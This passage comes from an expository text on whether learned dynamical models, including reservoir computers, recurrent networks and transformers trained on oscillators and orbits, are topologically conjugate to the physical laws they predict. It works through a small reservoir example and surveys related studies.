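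Both versions solved the cart and pole when given positions and angles passed through an invertible nonlinear map, but neither solved it from pixels. With the transformed inputs, rewards were about 850 for the simplest maps and 700 for the most complicated. The method can therefore handle the latent dynamics, and its failure on pixels is at least partly due to the difficulty of extracting the state from images.

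### Reservoir computers

A *reservoir computer* is a recurrent network whose internal weights are random and stay fixed. Training fits only a readout, usually linear, that predicts the next measurement from the network's state. Because the design is so simple, mathematicians have been able to prove the conditions under which the network's state is a faithful copy of the driving system's state.

An oscillator shows how a copy can arise. Suppose its amplitude is 1 and its phase θ advances by 90° per step, and the reservoir receives only the reading cos θ. A unit with internal weight a updates its value r to

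r′ = ar + cos θ.

If a lies between −1 and 1, the unit gradually forgets its starting value, and r settles to (sin θ − a cos θ)/(1 + a²). Two units with a = 0 and a = ½ then have the values

r₁ = sin θ,  r₂ = 0.8 sin θ − 0.4 cos θ.

Together, r₁ and r₂ determine the phase, because cos θ = 2r₁ − 2.5r₂. Although the reservoir never received a velocity, its state shows whether the weight is moving left or right. If both units had a = ½, their values would always be equal and the state would not show the direction. Changing either unit's a even slightly would fix this.

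An *embedding* is a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous on the states it reaches. Hart, Hook and Dawes (2020), in *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks*, proved that suitable reservoirs driven by measurements of an invertible system define a differentiable map from the system's states to the reservoir's. For typical measurements, random internal weights make this map an embedding with positive probability. Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2023), in *Learning Strange Attractors with Reservoir Systems*, showed that randomly generated linear reservoirs produce embeddings from typical measurements, a result that includes Takens's theorem on delay vectors as a special case. Hart (2025), in *Generic and Isometric Embeddings in Reservoir Computers*, proved that for a generic reservoir system, such a map exists and embeds the attractor of the driving system.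 "Generic" means that exceptions exist but small changes remove them, as with the two equal units.

When the map from the source's states to the driven reservoir's states is an embedding, the reservoir's motion is topologically conjugate to the source's. This conjugacy is not evidence of learning, because it holds for random weights before any training. The source supplies the dynamics by driving the reservoir at every step. Testing what the network has learned requires disconnecting the source and feeding the reservoir its own predictions.

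In the example, this means replacing the reading by u = 2r₁ − 2.5r₂, which gives

r₁′ = 2r₁ − 2.5r₂,  r₂′ = 2r₁ − 2r₂.

Every state of the autonomous network returns to itself after four steps, as every state of the oscillator does, and the network is linearly conjugate to the oscillator on the whole plane.

Real reservoirs have far more units than the source has dimensions, and the extra ones cause a problem that the driven network hides. Add a third unit with a = −½, which settles to r₃ = 0.8 sin θ + 0.4 cos θ. In the driven network, once it has settled, the quantity

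d = r₂ + r₃ − 1.6r₁

is always zero. The readout u = 2r₁ − 2.5r₂ + cd therefore fits the recordings perfectly for any number c. Once the network runs on its own predictions, however, d evolves by

d′ = (0.4c − 0.5)d.

With c = 0, a small error in d halves and changes sign at each step. With c = 5, it grows by 50% at each step, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 1 after about 57 steps. Both networks are exactly conjugate to the oscillator on the states with d = 0, but only the one with c = 0 stays near those states in practice.

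Engineers usually penalise large readout weights in training. In this example, the smallest weights that fit the data have c = 1.25, which removes any error in d after one step. This is lucky, because the penalty does not measure stability.

Hart, Hook and Dawes also showed that a large enough reservoir with a special random structure has a linear readout that predicts the next measurement to any desired accuracy. They concluded from this that if the source system is structurally stable, the dynamics of the trained autonomous network will be topologically conjugate to it. This conclusion does not cover a frictionless pendulum, which is not structurally stable.

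Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents from Data*, tested invariants. They trained reservoirs on the Lorenz system, disconnected them from its data and computed the three largest Lyapunov exponents of the autonomous networks. The Lorenz system's exponents are about 0.91, 0 and −14.6. Two reservoirs made good short-term forecasts, but their exponents differed. One had 0.90, 0.00 and −10.5, while the other's largest exponent was only 0.01, so it had nearly lost the chaos.

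A smooth conjugacy with bounded derivatives requires the positive and zero exponents to agree, but their agreement does not establish one. The disagreement on the third exponent is harder to interpret. The Lorenz attractor is extremely thin in the direction in which states contract, so recordings contain little information about the rate of contraction. The reservoir also has exponents that describe how errors like d grow or shrink, and these have no counterpart in the source. Because the exponents are listed by size, −10.5 could be one of these. The investigator would have to check whether the corresponding displacement lies along the embedded attractor or points away from it.

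Noise in the physical motion can supply some of the missing information, because it pushes the source system off its attractor and the recording then shows the system returning. Schmidt and colleagues trained world2vec on 71 chaotic systems, observed through a fixed nonlinear map into 50 dimensions. Without this noise, an affine map from latent to true states recovered a median of about 80% of the variation when the latent law was an ordinary network, and 70% when it was a polynomial. At the highest noise level, the medians were 98% and 97%. They attribute the improvement to noise adding variation in every direction of the state space, which identifiability theory requires for linear recovery.

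The experimenters also ran the learned law and the true law for 50 steps and compared the two after the same affine alignment. This directly tests approximate conjugacy with h restricted to affine maps, and the median score was close to 100% at high noise. The experimenters had given the polynomial models the true law's degree, which helped them find coordinates related to the true ones by an affine map. An affine change of coordinates turns a polynomial law into another of the same degree, while most nonlinear changes do not.

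### Fixed points of recurrent networks

Another approach compares networks by their fixed points without looking for a map between them. In *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics Across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of recurrent networks with several common architectures. The tasks were to remember three bits, produce a sine wave whose frequency depended on the input, and add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

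One study first compared the geometry of networks' internal states using methods that linearly align two sets of activity. The results depended strongly on the architecture. The study then searched each network for states that barely change in one step (approximate fixed points), linearized the motion around them, and traced which fixed points an input could move the network between. These measures were often similar across architectures, even where the geometry differed.

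Conjugacy preserves fixed points and their stability, so we would expect conjugate networks to agree in this way. However, the experiment did not construct a conjugating map h or rule out differences away from the fixed points. It also compared the networks with each other, not with a physical law.

The tasks themselves required some of the agreement. A network that remembers three bits indefinitely needs a persistent state for each of the eight combinations, so any successful design is likely to have eight stable fixed points. Invariants that the training does not require are more informative. For a network trained only on moderate swings of a frictionless pendulum, one such invariant would be the pair of growth and decay rates at the upright state, which are 1 and −1. None of the training swings comes near that state, so a latent rule with an unstable fixed point there and the same rates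 would have extended the law correctly beyond its data.

### Transformers trained on oscillators and orbits

Studies of transformers have mostly looked for physical quantities inside the network. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained transformers on linear oscillators with and without damping. For such a system, multiplying the current position and velocity by a fixed matrix gives the position and velocity one step later. They could predict the entries of this matrix from the network's internal activity, and changing the activity to match different entries altered the forecasts in predictable ways. They concluded that the transformers use the matrix to make their predictions.

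This is evidence about how the network calculates, and it comes closer to the law than a probe for position or velocity does, because the matrix is itself the one-step law. But the experiment did not test for a conjugacy or for the symplectic pairing. Neither did *From Kepler to Newton*, which gives evidence about the quantities a transformer computes when it continues a planet's orbit.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer could reuse what it had learned. They first trained it to predict planetary orbits, and its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it further on a small amount of data to output the force on a planet. A search for a formula that fitted its outputs returned physically meaningless formulas instead of Newton's law, and the formulas changed with the sample of solar systems.

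That result counts against the idea that the transformer had Newton's law in a form it could readily apply to a new task. It does not rule out a conjugacy between the transformer's forecasts and the planets' motion, because a rule can predict that motion correctly without representing force as a separate quantity. An investigator could test for a conjugacy by running the transformer on its own output, using only the windows of positions that real orbits produce, and checking whether a single map from these windows to positions and velocities commutes with the motion at every step.
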